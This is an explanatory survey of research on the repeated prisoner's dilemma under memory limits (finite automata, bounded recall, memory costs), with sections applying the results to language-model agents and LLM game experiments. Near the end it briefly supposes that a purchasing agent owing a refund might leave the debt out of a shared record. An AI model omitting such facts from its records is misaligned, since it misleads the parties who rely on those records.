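With the weaker requirement, permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both possible. Rubinstein and Abreu showed that the average payoffs must come either from a mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection or from a mixture of the two outcomes in which only one player defects. This still excludes much of what the folk theorem allows. For example, if both players cooperate in two rounds out of three and player 1 defects alone in the third, player 1 averages 7/3 and player 2 averages 1. Both get more than they would from permanent defection, but no equilibrium has these averages.

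In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) proved that the outcomes ruled out by the 1988 result become possible again if players can choose their machines at random and each state has a small but real cost. Their machines begin with a punishment phase, then play a long fixed sequence and later reuse some of its states to produce the intended outcome. An opponent who knew which states a machine reuses could exploit it, but finding out takes a much larger machine, and the gain doesn't cover the cost of the extra memory. If players cannot randomise, the 1988 result still holds when each state has a small real cost.

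### Machines that compete in a population

Evolutionary models test whether a population that uses one machine can resist a small number of mutants that use another. Binmore and Samuelson (1991) modified the usual definition of stability in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* and found that cooperation survives. A stable population can consist entirely of "tat-for-tit", another name for the show-off machine. More generally, only outcomes that maximise the players' total payoff are viable, which here means cooperating in almost every round.

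*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) explains that Binmore and Samuelson's modification changes when memory counts. Suppose everyone always defects and a few mutants use grim. A grim machine loses 1 in its first round against a defector and nothing after that, so both types average 0 against the population. The standard definition breaks this tie by counting states, and the defectors win because they have one state and grim has two. Binmore and Samuelson's definition compares how the two types do against the mutants before counting states. Grim averages 2 against grim and a defector averages 0, so the mutants spread.

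If mutants make up a share *ε* of the population and each state lowers a player's payoff by *k*, a grim mutant gains 2*ε* from meeting other mutants and loses *k* for its extra state. It spreads if 2*ε* is greater than *k*. When *k* is 0.01, the mutants must make up more than half a per cent of the population. The modified definition in effect treats *k* as negligible even compared with a tiny *ε*, and the standard definition does the opposite. Swinkels and Samuelson (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability with Lexicographic Preferences*, trace the difference to the order in which *ε* and *k* go to zero.

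Volij proved that the only stable machine under the standard definition of stability is one that always defects. A population of tat-for-tit is vulnerable to a mutant that defects once and then cooperates whatever the other player does. The mutant saves no memory, since it also has two states, but it does exactly as well as tat-for-tit, so nothing prevents it from becoming common by chance. Constant defectors can then exploit the mutants, which never punish defection.

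Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, point out that Binmore and Samuelson recognised such mutants but did not examine whether they allow other mutants to invade. In their own model, which subtracts a fixed cost for each state, constant defection is again the only evolutionarily stable strategy, but it was not universal in simulations. According to the published version (2019), average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and the level expected without memory costs, depending on the size of the cost and the population. Evolution can therefore sustain a good deal of cooperation when the cost of memory is small, but it doesn't guarantee any.

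### How much depends on the assumptions

A player who deletes grim's hostile state to save memory ignores how the other player will respond. *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Chen, 2010) assumes instead that players simplify a machine only if the resulting pair of machines would still be an equilibrium if memory were free. Two grim machines then survive, because the only one-state machine that does as well against grim is constant cooperation, and a player who switched to it would give the other a reason to defect.

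The results also depend on how memory is measured. Rubinstein calls his count of states naive and suggests that a better measure might include the complexity of the transition function. If the measure also counted each move a machine responds to, tat-for-tit would lose its threat even in the 1988 version, because a player could reduce its machine's complexity by ignoring the other player's moves after the first round. Two of Chen's three measures have the opposite effect. They don't count permanent punishment states like grim's, so deleting the hostile state doesn't reduce complexity, and the original argument against grim fails.

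Ranking memory strictly below payoff matters less. If each state costs *k* per round, a tat-for-tit player nets 2 − 2*k* against another tat-for-tit player, while a constant defector nets 1.5 − *k* against the same opponent. Tat-for-tit is the better choice as long as *k* is below 0.5, a quarter of the payoff from cooperation.

The model also assumes that machines never make mistakes. If the other player sometimes defected by accident, a machine would use its hostile state, which might then be worth keeping. Volij reports that Fudenberg and Maskin found the cooperative payoff to be the only evolutionarily stable one in a version with mistakes, given particular assumptions about how players regard those mistakes.

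Rubinstein explicitly ignores the effort of finding a good strategy. A player can be sure a punishment state is useless only if it knows how the other machine will behave. A player that had to learn this from experience might reasonably keep the punishment state for a long time.

### Would an AI agent discard its threats?

The fee per state has a fairly close counterpart in AI agents. The program sends the retained text to the model at every call, so a rule takes up space each time, whether or not it applies. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds that the complexity costs of a strategy accumulate over all the environments an agent faces. But a twenty-word rule fills very little of a million-token window, and the space it takes up would rarely be reason enough to delete it.

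The result applies only if something removes rules because nothing has triggered them. A summariser might do this if it favours recently used information. Training might also do it. MemAgent, for instance, learns what to keep by being rewarded for good final answers, so it isn't rewarded for keeping a rule that never affects an answer during training.

Suppose a purchasing agent has a note to stop ordering from any supplier that delivers late. After a hundred punctual deliveries, a summary omits the note. Orders and deliveries continue as before, so nobody notices a loss. Problems start only if the supplier's agent delivers late once, sees that the orders continue, and begins delivering late regularly. This example is conjecture, since the papers on automata study abstract machines rather than language models.

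If the conjecture is right, the 1986 version fits these agents better, because a program may compact an agent's history many times during one task. Refusing one late delivery at the start would show the supplier that the agent can punish, but later summaries could still drop the note. A rule in a system prompt that compaction leaves unchanged is more like one of Chen's free punishment states, and the agent would keep it no matter how rarely it applied.

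## Cooperation when memory is capped and the last round is known

Rubinstein's players never reach a last round, so the threat of later defection can deter them for as long as they remember it. When both players know which round is the last, such threats fail even with unlimited memory. Too little memory can then help the players, because a player who cannot count the rounds cannot wait until the last one to defect.

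### Why a known ending removes cooperation

Suppose two players with unlimited memory play the prisoner's dilemma for exactly *N* rounds, and each wants to maximize its own total payoff. No punishment can follow round *N*, so both defect in it. Because they will defect in round *N* whatever happens in round *N* − 1, they have no reason to cooperate in round *N* − 1 either. The same argument applies to round *N* − 2, and so on back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction.

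Even threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out cannot sustain cooperation. If a pair of strategies allows any cooperation, there is a last round in which either player might cooperate. That player could gain by defecting in that round and every later one. Both players were going to defect in the later rounds anyway, so the player loses nothing there by deviating, and the original pair is not an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, therefore, both players always defect, which Neyman contrasts with experiments in which people do manage some cooperation.

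### Too few states to count to the end

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) assumes that players reason perfectly but use automata with a limited number of states. A five-round game shows why this limit matters. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table gives the results of several plans against tit for tat.

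| Plan | Points in each round | Total | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Defect only in round 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 16 | 5 |
| Defect from round 4 on | 3, 3, 3, 4, 1 | 14 | 4 |
| Defect in rounds 1, 3 and 5 | 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Always defect | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 1 |

The only way to beat steady cooperation is to cooperate for four rounds and defect in round 5, which takes five states. The other player cooperates throughout the first four rounds, so the machine gets the same input each time. If it returned to an earlier state, it would keep repeating the same cooperative moves and never defect. It therefore needs a separate cooperating state for each of the first four rounds and a fifth state for the defection.

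No other plan that includes a defection earns more than 14 points. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 4 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Defecting from some round until the end gains a point if that round is the last, and otherwise loses at least one. With a cap of two, three or four states, nobody can improve on tit for tat's 15 points, so two tit-for-tat machines are an equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes the general case, with *N* rounds and a cap anywhere from 2 to *N* − 1.

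The cap makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since constant defection is still an equilibrium. Cooperation also depends on the machines having to count the rounds themselves. If the game displayed the round number, a machine could defect in round 5 without remembering anything.

### Caps far above the number of rounds

In a game of *N* rounds, two tit-for-tat machines stop being an equilibrium once the players have *N* states. But Neyman also proved that more elaborate machines can sustain cooperation under much larger caps. For any whole number *k*, if the game is long enough and both caps lie between *N*^(1/*k*) and *N*ᵏ, some equilibrium gives each player an average within 1/*k* of the cooperative payoff. For *k* = 3 and a game of 1,000 rounds, the caps could range from ten states to a billion, and each player would average at least 2.67 points. The theorem does not establish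 whether 1,000 rounds are long enough.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) estimated more closely how much memory rules out cooperation, in two results that Halpern (2008) reports in *Computer Science and Game Theory*. In a game of *N* rounds, if both players have at least 2^(*N*−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. If at least one player has fewer than 2^(*cN*) states, where *c* = *ε*/(12(1 + *ε*)), and *N* is large enough, some equilibrium gives each player an average above 3 − *ε* points per round. For an average above 2 points, *ε* is 1 and *c* is 1/24, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the cap could be as high as about 3.5 trillion states. The capped player still needs more than one state, because a one-state machine cannot punish the other player for defecting.

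*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Neyman, 1998) extends this to two-player games in general and to many more outcomes. Let *m*₁ be the smaller cap and *m*₂ the larger. As *N* grows, *m*₁ must grow without limit but more slowly than any exponential function of *N*, so that (log *m*₁)/*N* goes to zero. There is no upper limit on *m*₂. In the prisoner's dilemma, the possible equilibrium average payoffs then approach the full set that the folk theorem allows in the endless game, which is every feasible pair that gives each player at least 1 point per round.

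Other games must also have a feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other player could force on them. For the player with more memory, Neyman calculates this lowest payoff as if the opponent could punish only with a fixed action, because a large machine might learn to predict a small one's random-looking moves. If (log *m*₂)/*m*₁ and (log *m*₂)/*N* also go to zero, he can drop this condition, and the equilibrium payoffs converge to those of the endless game. Every game also has a constant *c* such that memory caps of at least *e*^(*cN*) states make no difference.

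### How a long pattern fills the memory

These equilibria give the machines so much to remember that they have no states left for counting rounds. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* outline Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's method. Each player draws a random "business card", a sequence of *d* moves, and plays it in the first *d* rounds. The players spend the next *d* rounds evening out any difference in score. They then repeatedly cooperate for a fixed number of rounds and prove that they still remember both cards. If a player departs from the pattern, the other defects for the rest of the game.

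For the proof, the players combine the two cards into one sequence of moves, for example by cooperating where the cards agree and defecting where they differ. Both then make the same move in every round of the proof, so neither scores more than the other. A player who has forgotten the other's card cannot work out the sequence.

Suppose each card has ten moves and each loop has 90 rounds of cooperation followed by ten rounds of proof. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cards. The machine has to remember the other player's card throughout the 100-round loop, which takes about 100,000 states (1,024 × 100). If memory is capped only slightly above that, the machine has no room to count completed loops, so it cannot recognise the last round.

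If the player gave up on some cards to free states for counting rounds, it would lose more than it gained on average. In a game of 1,000 rounds, counting to the end for one card takes about 900 extra states, as many as the machine uses for nine other cards. Counting earns a single point, and only in the one game out of 1,024 in which that card comes up. If one of the nine neglected cards comes up, the player fails the first proof and loses more than 1,500 points over the rest of the game.

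### When one player has more memory

Cooperation can survive even if only one player is unable to count the rounds. In the five-round game, suppose player 1 has at most three states and player 2 has no limit. Player 1 uses tit for tat. Player 2 does the same for four rounds and then defects, so player 1 earns 12 points and player 2 earns 16. Player 1 could get 14 by defecting from round 4 on, but that takes four states. Player 1 can't earn more than 12 with three states, so this pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

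If both players had at most three states, they could get 15 points each, and if neither had a limit, they would get 5 each. Suppose they openly chose their memory beforehand and then settled on the most cooperative of these outcomes. Each would like to be the only one able to count, but if both can, they each do worst. Against an opponent with unlimited memory, a player gets 12 points with three states but only 5 with unlimited memory. Choosing memory is therefore a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

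A memory cap therefore works as a commitment. Player 1 cannot defect in round 4, so player 2 has no reason to defect first in round 3. This works only if player 2 knows about the cap. If player 1 secretly had four states, player 1 would take the 14 points, and if player 2 suspected this, cooperation would start to break down from the last round backward.

A larger memory could be more dangerous in games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, one player picks heads or tails, and the other wins a point for guessing the choice and loses a point for missing it. Players of equal ability can each average zero by choosing at random. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much more memory a guesser needs to win consistently when the game goes on forever. His guesser holds a plan for every machine the opponent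 could be using and switches plans whenever the opponent's moves rule one out. This requires a very large number of states, because with two actions there are about 10²³ descriptions of machines with just ten states. Neyman later showed that a guesser needs far fewer states, though still exponentially many.

Ben-Porath's main result is that a player needs exponentially more memory than its opponent to gain a lasting advantage. If the smaller machine has *n* states, the larger has *Q*(*n*), and (ln *Q*(*n*))/*n* goes to zero as *n* grows, the average result approaches that of a fair game. The player with the smaller machine can defend itself by drawing *n* random moves in advance and repeating them. For example, suppose the smaller machine has 1,000 states and the guesser has a million. The guesser's state at the start of a cycle determines how it will guess for the next 1,000 moves. From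 any given state, its chance of guessing at least 600 correctly is at most about 2 in a billion. With a million possible starting states, the chance that at least one of them does so well is at most 0.2 per cent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-state machine that always defects guarantees its player an average of at least 1 point per round, however large the opponent's machine is. But a less flexible player may be able to demand more than an equal share. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) considers an endless game between a player with unlimited abilities and one who must use a "connected" finite automaton, which can get from any of its states to any other. The unlimited player can experiment without doing permanent damage, work out which automaton it faces and then play the best reply. Gilboa and Samet prove that this player has a dominant strategy, one that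 is best whatever automaton the other player has chosen, and show that the weaker player can sometimes exploit this to "blackmail" the stronger one.

With the payoffs above, a machine with three states is enough for such blackmail.

| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Cooperate | Take | Penalty |
| Take | Defect | Share | Take |
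| Penalty | Defect | Take | Penalty |

The stronger player does best to cooperate in every round, which earns 3 and 0 points alternately, an average of 1.5. Defecting whenever the machine shares earns 4 points, but the player must then cooperate twice for 0 points before the machine shares again, so the average is only 1.33. Defecting in every round averages 1. The weaker player averages 3.5, more than the 3 points available from full cooperation. The stronger player would like to hold out for better terms, but the weaker player knows that the stronger one will adapt to whatever machine it meets. The weaker player's advantage comes from being unable to change its machine during play rather than from having few states. The advantage disappears in games of pure conflict, where Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can limit any finite automaton to the payoff it could guarantee for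 itself.

### Fragile patterns and the price of counting

Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that most of these results achieve cooperation by "exhausting" the machine with a complicated pattern, an approach that would collapse if the players sometimes made mistakes. This is a strong objection to the business cards, because one wrong move in a proof leads to defection for the rest of the game. It is weaker against the small caps that make tit for tat stable. There, a mistake makes the two players take turns defecting, which lowers their scores but still leaves them with an average of 2 points rather than 1.

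One proposal limits time instead of memory. The game lasts for a fixed number of clock ticks, every comparison takes a tick, and a round happens only if both players move. The grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, needs one comparison per round to check whether the other player cooperated. A player who also wants to defect at the end must compare a counter with the length of the game. That extra comparison makes the player miss a tick, which grim treats as a defection, so the punishment starts before the last round.

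Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) lets players use as much memory as they like, but subtracts from their payoffs an amount that can depend on a program's running time, memory use or size. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) applies this to the prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Before any deduction for memory, the best reply to tit for tat is to defect only in the last round, but this takes extra memory to keep track of the round number. If players discount later payoffs, the gain from that defection is small in a long game. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 rounds, one extra point at the end is worth less than 0.007 points at the start. If the deduction for tracking the round is larger than this gain, tit for tat is an equilibrium without any complicated pattern. If the deduction applies to only one player, that player can use tit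 for tat while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects, as in the unequal five-round game.

The charge must exempt tit for tat, though, or the threat would disappear, as it does in Rubinstein's model. One way to do this is to show each player the other's last move and charge only for remembering anything older. Without such an exemption, permanent cooperation needs machines like tat-for-tit, which use their punishment states at the start. Muhammad and Joseph (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* how high the charge can go in the endless game before these machines stop sustaining cooperation. With the payoffs used here, the limit is half a point per state per round.

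Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their framework can justify almost any behaviour if the modeller penalizes the alternatives heavily enough. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know are imperfect because switching takes effort. Some games in their model also have no equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors when random choices carry a larger penalty than fixed ones. A penalty for randomness would undermine the business cards too, because a player would do better by always using the same card, and an opponent who expected that card could use the spare states to count rounds.

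### Language-model agents and the last round

Few language-model agents have too little memory to count rounds. A 1,000-token summary has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which gives an agent about 2^16,610 states. In any game of up to roughly 16,600 rounds, two such agents have enough states for Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's negative result to apply, so constant defection is the only equilibrium. If the agents still cooperate up to a known last round, the size of their memory does not explain it. They may have learned to cooperate in training, or may not reason backwards from the end. A penalty for using memory doesn't explain it much better, because storing the current round number takes only a few tokens.

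An agent can still lose count by accident. A summary may omit the number of rounds played, or truncation may remove the message giving the total. The agent then cannot time a final defection unless it can recover the missing number from a file, a tool or the other agent's messages. This loss protects cooperation only if the other agent knows about it, and the other agent has little to rely on if the summaries drop the count only some of the time.

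## Cooperation when only recent rounds are remembered

A player with bounded recall remembers only the last *k* rounds, so it forgets every older fact unless recent play repeats it. This limits which threats the player can make and determines how quickly cooperation recovers from a mistake.

### Which grudges fit in a short window

Researchers define bounded recall in two ways. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) calls a strategy reactive-*n* if it depends only on the other player's last *n* moves, and memory-*n* if it can also depend on the player's own last *n* moves.

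A reactive player, which remembers only the other player's last *n* moves, cannot use the grim strategy, which punishes a defection forever. Once the other player has cooperated for *n* rounds, its remembered moves are the same as those of someone who has never defected. If the player also remembers its own moves, one round of memory is enough to use the grim strategy. It cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise, so each of its defections causes the next. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, point out that such a player can use its own actions to store whatever it wants to remember.

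Some punishment strategies cannot be carried out by an agent that remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds, however large that number is. Ben-Porath describes an automaton with three states that punishes a defection in round 1 forever but forgives a later one as soon as the other player cooperates again. After a long enough run of mutual defection, the remembered rounds are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell whether to forgive when the other player finally cooperates.

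A player may also be able to prevent punishment by cooperating until both players forget a past departure from the agreed pattern. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011) show this in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* with two players who take turns being the only one to defect. Suppose they remember ten rounds and plan to defect forever if they remember any departure from this pattern. The threat is credible only if each player would want to carry it out after every possible history, including one in which somebody departed ten rounds ago and both have followed the pattern since. Under the plan, both should now defect. But if it is player 1's turn to cooperate, player 1 can do so and accept one bad round. The departure is then too old to remember, so the players go back to taking turns, which is better for player 1 than endless defection. The threat is therefore not credible. If the players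 decide to forgive departures that old, the same argument applies to a departure nine rounds back, and eventually to every departure.

### What one accidental defection does

Suppose again that each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. Both players use the same strategy, but player A defects by accident in round 2. The table shows A's move and then B's, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

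| Round | Tit for tat | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (A's accident) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | D, D |

Under tit for tat, B copies A's accidental defection in round 3, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting. Each player sees only the other's last move, so neither can tell that the defection it is copying was a response to its own.

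A player using win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after getting 3 or 4 points and changes it after getting 0 or 1. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects. After the accident, A defects again because it scored well, and B switches to defection because it scored badly. Both then get 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation in round 4.

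If accidents are rare but keep happening, the difference between the strategies grows. Two tit-for-tat players who are taking turns defecting continue until the next accident, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting. In the long run they spend a quarter of the time cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter defecting, for an average of 2 points. Two win-stay lose-shift players average almost 3. However, win-stay lose-shift is weak against a constant defector, because it cooperates every other round and so averages only half a point. The defector averages 2.5, still less than it would get by cooperating.

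Kretz (2018), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes how little memory these two strategies need. But tit for tat has another weakness. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, cites an earlier finding that, among strategies that see one round and do not randomise, only grim, win-stay lose-shift and constant defection can be the best reply to themselves after every possible history. Tit for tat fails this test because B would do better to ignore A's accident, which would give both players 3 points per round from then on.

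### Holding out against a longer memory

In 1988, Ehud Lehrer studied zero-sum games in which one player remembers more recent rounds than the other. Ben-Porath reports that the result resembles the one for automata, in that a player gains a lasting advantage only by remembering exponentially more than the opponent.

Neyman and Okada (2009) retell the idea of the proof in *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall*. In matching pennies, the weaker player draws a long random sequence of heads and tails before the game. If no block of *k* moves occurs twice, the player can tell from the last *k* moves how far it has got, so it can play the whole sequence without counting. The chance that some block repeats in a sequence of *T* moves is at most (*T* − *k*)²/2 × (1/2)*ᵏ*. With 1,000 moves and a recall of 30 rounds, this is less than 1 in 2,000. However much the opponent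 remembers, it in effect faces fresh coin tosses.

Neyman and Okada also let a player's recall grow during the game. In matching pennies, a player can break even against an opponent with perfect memory if the player's recall grows somewhat faster than 2 log₂ *t*, where *t* is the round number. At round one million, 2 log₂ *t* is about 40 rounds. If the player's recall stays below ½ log₂ *t*, which is about ten rounds at round one million, the opponent can win almost every round in the long run.

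These results matter more when several players coordinate against another than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can protect itself by always defecting. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) gives an example in which player 3 loses a point whenever all three players pick the same side of a coin. If the other two choose independently at random, player 3 loses a quarter of the time, but if they always match each other, player 3 loses half the time. To keep player 3 from predicting their choices, the two can repeat a joint sequence so long that player 3 has forgotten the last repetition when the next begins. In some games this works even when player 3 remembers several times as many rounds as they do. Bavly and Peretz prove that this method stops working once player 3's recall grows faster than in proportion to theirs.

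### When forgetting makes cooperation certain

Under the folk theorem, cooperation is possible, but so are bad outcomes. Aumann and Sorin looked for conditions under which players must end up cooperating. They studied games of common interest, in which one outcome is better for both players than any other. In their simplest example, each player gets 2 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second and 0 if their choices differ. They could still get stuck on the second option, since neither gains by switching alone.

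In the theorem, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is a machine with a fixed strategy that depends only on its opponent's last few moves. The possible machines must include, for each action, one that always repeats it. If the game is long enough and the chance of meeting a machine is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and every such equilibrium gives both players close to the best payoff.

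The proof starts from a supposed equilibrium in which the players keep choosing the second option. Player 1 could start choosing the first option every time. Player 2 would conclude that it faces a machine, experiment to find out which one, and discover that choosing the first option yields a payoff of 2. Player 1 would therefore gain by switching, so the bad outcome is not an equilibrium.

This works only if experiments are safe. If player 2 thought the machine might punish one wrong move forever, it might not risk experimenting. A machine with short recall forgets the experiment after a few rounds. Aumann and Sorin show that the theorem fails if the machines can keep punishing a wrong move forever, as machines that see their own recent moves can.

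The prisoner's dilemma is not a game of common interest, because each player would most like to be the only one to defect. But Aumann and Sorin report a 1978 calculation for it by Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, made with Jonathan Cave's help. If each player sees only the other's last move, there are eight strategies. The three economists repeatedly removed any strategy that never did better than another and sometimes did worse. Only tit for tat with a cooperative first move remained. They had no theoretical explanation for the result.

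### Writing the past into present moves

A player who forgets old rounds can still learn about them if recent moves encode them. In *Repeated games with one-memory*, Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) prove that one round of memory is enough for the folk theorem if players are patient and have a rich enough set of actions, such as any price in a range. They start with an equilibrium between players who remember everything, in which each strictly prefers to follow the plan. They then change every action by a tiny amount that differs from one history to the next, so that the last round's actions identify the entire history. The changes are too small to make anyone abandon the plan. Two shops could record their history this way in the last decimal places of their prices.

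With only a few actions, players need another way to show which plan they are following. According to Barlo and colleagues, Hamid Sabourian worked out in 1998 which outcomes patient players with finite memory can sustain, assuming that the moves in any two plans differ for at least three players. This assumption lets everyone identify a single player who departs from the plan, because the moves then differ from the intended plan for one player and from every other plan for at least two. If two plans differed for only two players, one departure could leave the moves differing from each plan for one player, and nobody could tell which of the two had departed.

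This condition rules out games with two players. The 2011 paper by Barlo and colleagues removes it by having players insert special sequences of moves at regular intervals. A player who remembers enough rounds to include one of these sequences can tell whether the players are cooperating or punishing someone, and who is being punished. Patient players with a long enough finite memory can then come as close as they like to any payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold them to, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

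A player can also summarize the past in a single number. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) describes "reactive learning" strategies, in which a player remembers the last round and its own probability of cooperating in that round. For example, it might set its new probability to 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the other player has just cooperated. This probability then reflects every earlier round, with less weight on older ones.

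Language-model agents can choose from a very wide range of messages, so they can use them to keep a record of earlier rounds. Suppose two purchasing agents each see only the latest exchange, but end every message with a line such as "two late deliveries so far, one refund owed". The record lasts as long as they keep copying it forward. A shared file has the same effect without the copying, so the number of recent exchanges they see no longer limits which agreements they can enforce.

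The theorem assumes that players have a reason to write the record correctly, because a false entry is a departure that triggers punishment. Without that threat, an agent that owes a refund might leave it out. If the two agents' records disagree and neither remembers the facts, they cannot tell which record is false. This may be why *Repeated games with one-memory* also requires, in two-player games, that the same punishment work for both players. A log that neither agent can edit would avoid the problem.

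### When a longer memory brings no advantage

*Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) summarises William Press and Freeman Dyson's 2012 finding that a player gains nothing by remembering more than its opponent. Suppose the opponent uses tit for tat and a player with a longer memory defects in every fourth round. The player earns 0, 3, 3 and 4 points in each cycle, an average of 2.5. It defects after half of the rounds in which both cooperated, and it cooperates after any other outcome. A player that remembers only the last round can also average 2.5 points by defecting at random half the time after mutual cooperation and cooperating otherwise.

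A player who remembers one round can imitate this by tossing a coin after each round of mutual cooperation and defecting on heads. Its defections come at irregular intervals, but each outcome occurs equally often in the long run, so it also averages 2.5. The same replacement works against any opponent who reacts only to the last round, because only the frequency of each reply matters against such an opponent.

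Ueda proves a related result, that if the opponent does not distinguish two histories, the best reply does not need to either. Levínský, Neyman and Zelený extend this result to summaries. If all the other players act on a summary that they can update from the old summary and the latest moves, some best reply uses only that summary. So when two agents work from the same running summary, neither gains by secretly keeping the full transcript. This assumes a fixed update rule, which a language model's summaries do not follow.

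The Max Planck Institute reports that a player can manage with even less memory than its opponent if the opponent uses a reactive strategy and the game is "additive", meaning that the effects of the two players' moves add up. The payoffs used here are additive because cooperating always takes 1 point from the cooperating player and gives the other player 3.

Press and Dyson's argument concerns average payoffs in an endless game against one opponent whose strategy is fixed. In a game with a known last round, a player can score higher by counting rounds, as in the five-round game against tit for tat. A player may also need a long record to find out what strategy the opponent is using. With several opponents, it has to remember what each one did.

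In an evolving population, a strategy also has to do well against copies of itself. The two players in the example score the same against tit for tat but differently against copies of themselves. Two players who defect together in every fourth round average 2.5 points, while two coin tossers average 2.43 if they return to cooperation after mutual defection.

In the simplest version of Kretz's tournament, the winner also depended on the payoffs and on whether strategies played against themselves. This version used the same eight strategies as the 1978 calculation. Each strategy played every other one and itself, those that scored below average dropped out, and the rest played again. Tit for tat won with the payoffs used here, but constant defection won when a lone defector got 5 points instead of 4. Constant defection also won with the 4-point payoff if strategies did not play against themselves.

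In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (2017), Christian Hilbe and colleagues looked for strategies with longer memories that would keep cooperating with each other, recover from mistakes and punish defectors. This led them to a family of rules in which a player cooperates only if all players made the same move as one another in each of the last *k* rounds. With *k* = 1, this is win-stay lose-shift. These strategies evolved readily in their simulations.

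Each defection leads to *k* rounds of mutual defection, so a larger *k* means a longer punishment. If a lone defector gets 5 points, win-stay lose-shift (*k* = 1) barely deters defection, because defecting once and being punished once gives 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as two rounds of cooperation. With *k* = 2, the defector gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, while three rounds of cooperation would give 9.

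Longer punishment also means that each mistake interrupts cooperation for longer. Two players who follow the same rule always intend the same move, so their moves differ only when one of them makes a mistake. If this happens in 1 per cent of rounds, they intend to cooperate in 0.99*ᵏ* of rounds, which is 98 per cent when *k* is 2 but only 45 per cent when *k* is 80.

### Experiments with people and language models

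Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind tested how limited memory affects human cooperation in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998). Students played the game either without interruption or alternating with the card-matching game Memory. When the card game occupied their working memory, more of them used a generous form of tit for tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, instead of a strategy like win-stay lose-shift. The generous strategy is easier to follow because it requires remembering only the other player's last move.

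In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play ten-round games. GPT-4 behaved much like the grim strategy, in that it kept defecting against an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated. The models saw the whole history, so the experiment does not show whether a shorter record would have made them more forgiving.

Few studies vary the amount of history directly. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models in two settings. In one, both players had memory and kept the same partner. In the other, a player with memory faced changing opponents without memory. All five models cooperated at different rates from humans in both settings. Because the settings differed in both memory and partners, comparing them cannot isolate the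 effect of either.

The main evidence comes from *The Memory Curse* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026). They tested seven open models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game (players contribute to a shared pot), a trust game and the traveller's dilemma (two players submit claims and the lower claimant gets a bonus). Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and saw between 0 and 80 past rounds. The researchers instructed the models to reason in writing, to aim for long-term reward and to expect another round with a high probability, such as 99 per cent. They ran each combination three times. The table gives some of the cooperation rates, in per cent.

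| Game and model | 0 rounds visible | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Mistral-7B | 81.7 | 100 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 85.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, the other five models | 2.7 to 54.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
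| Traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

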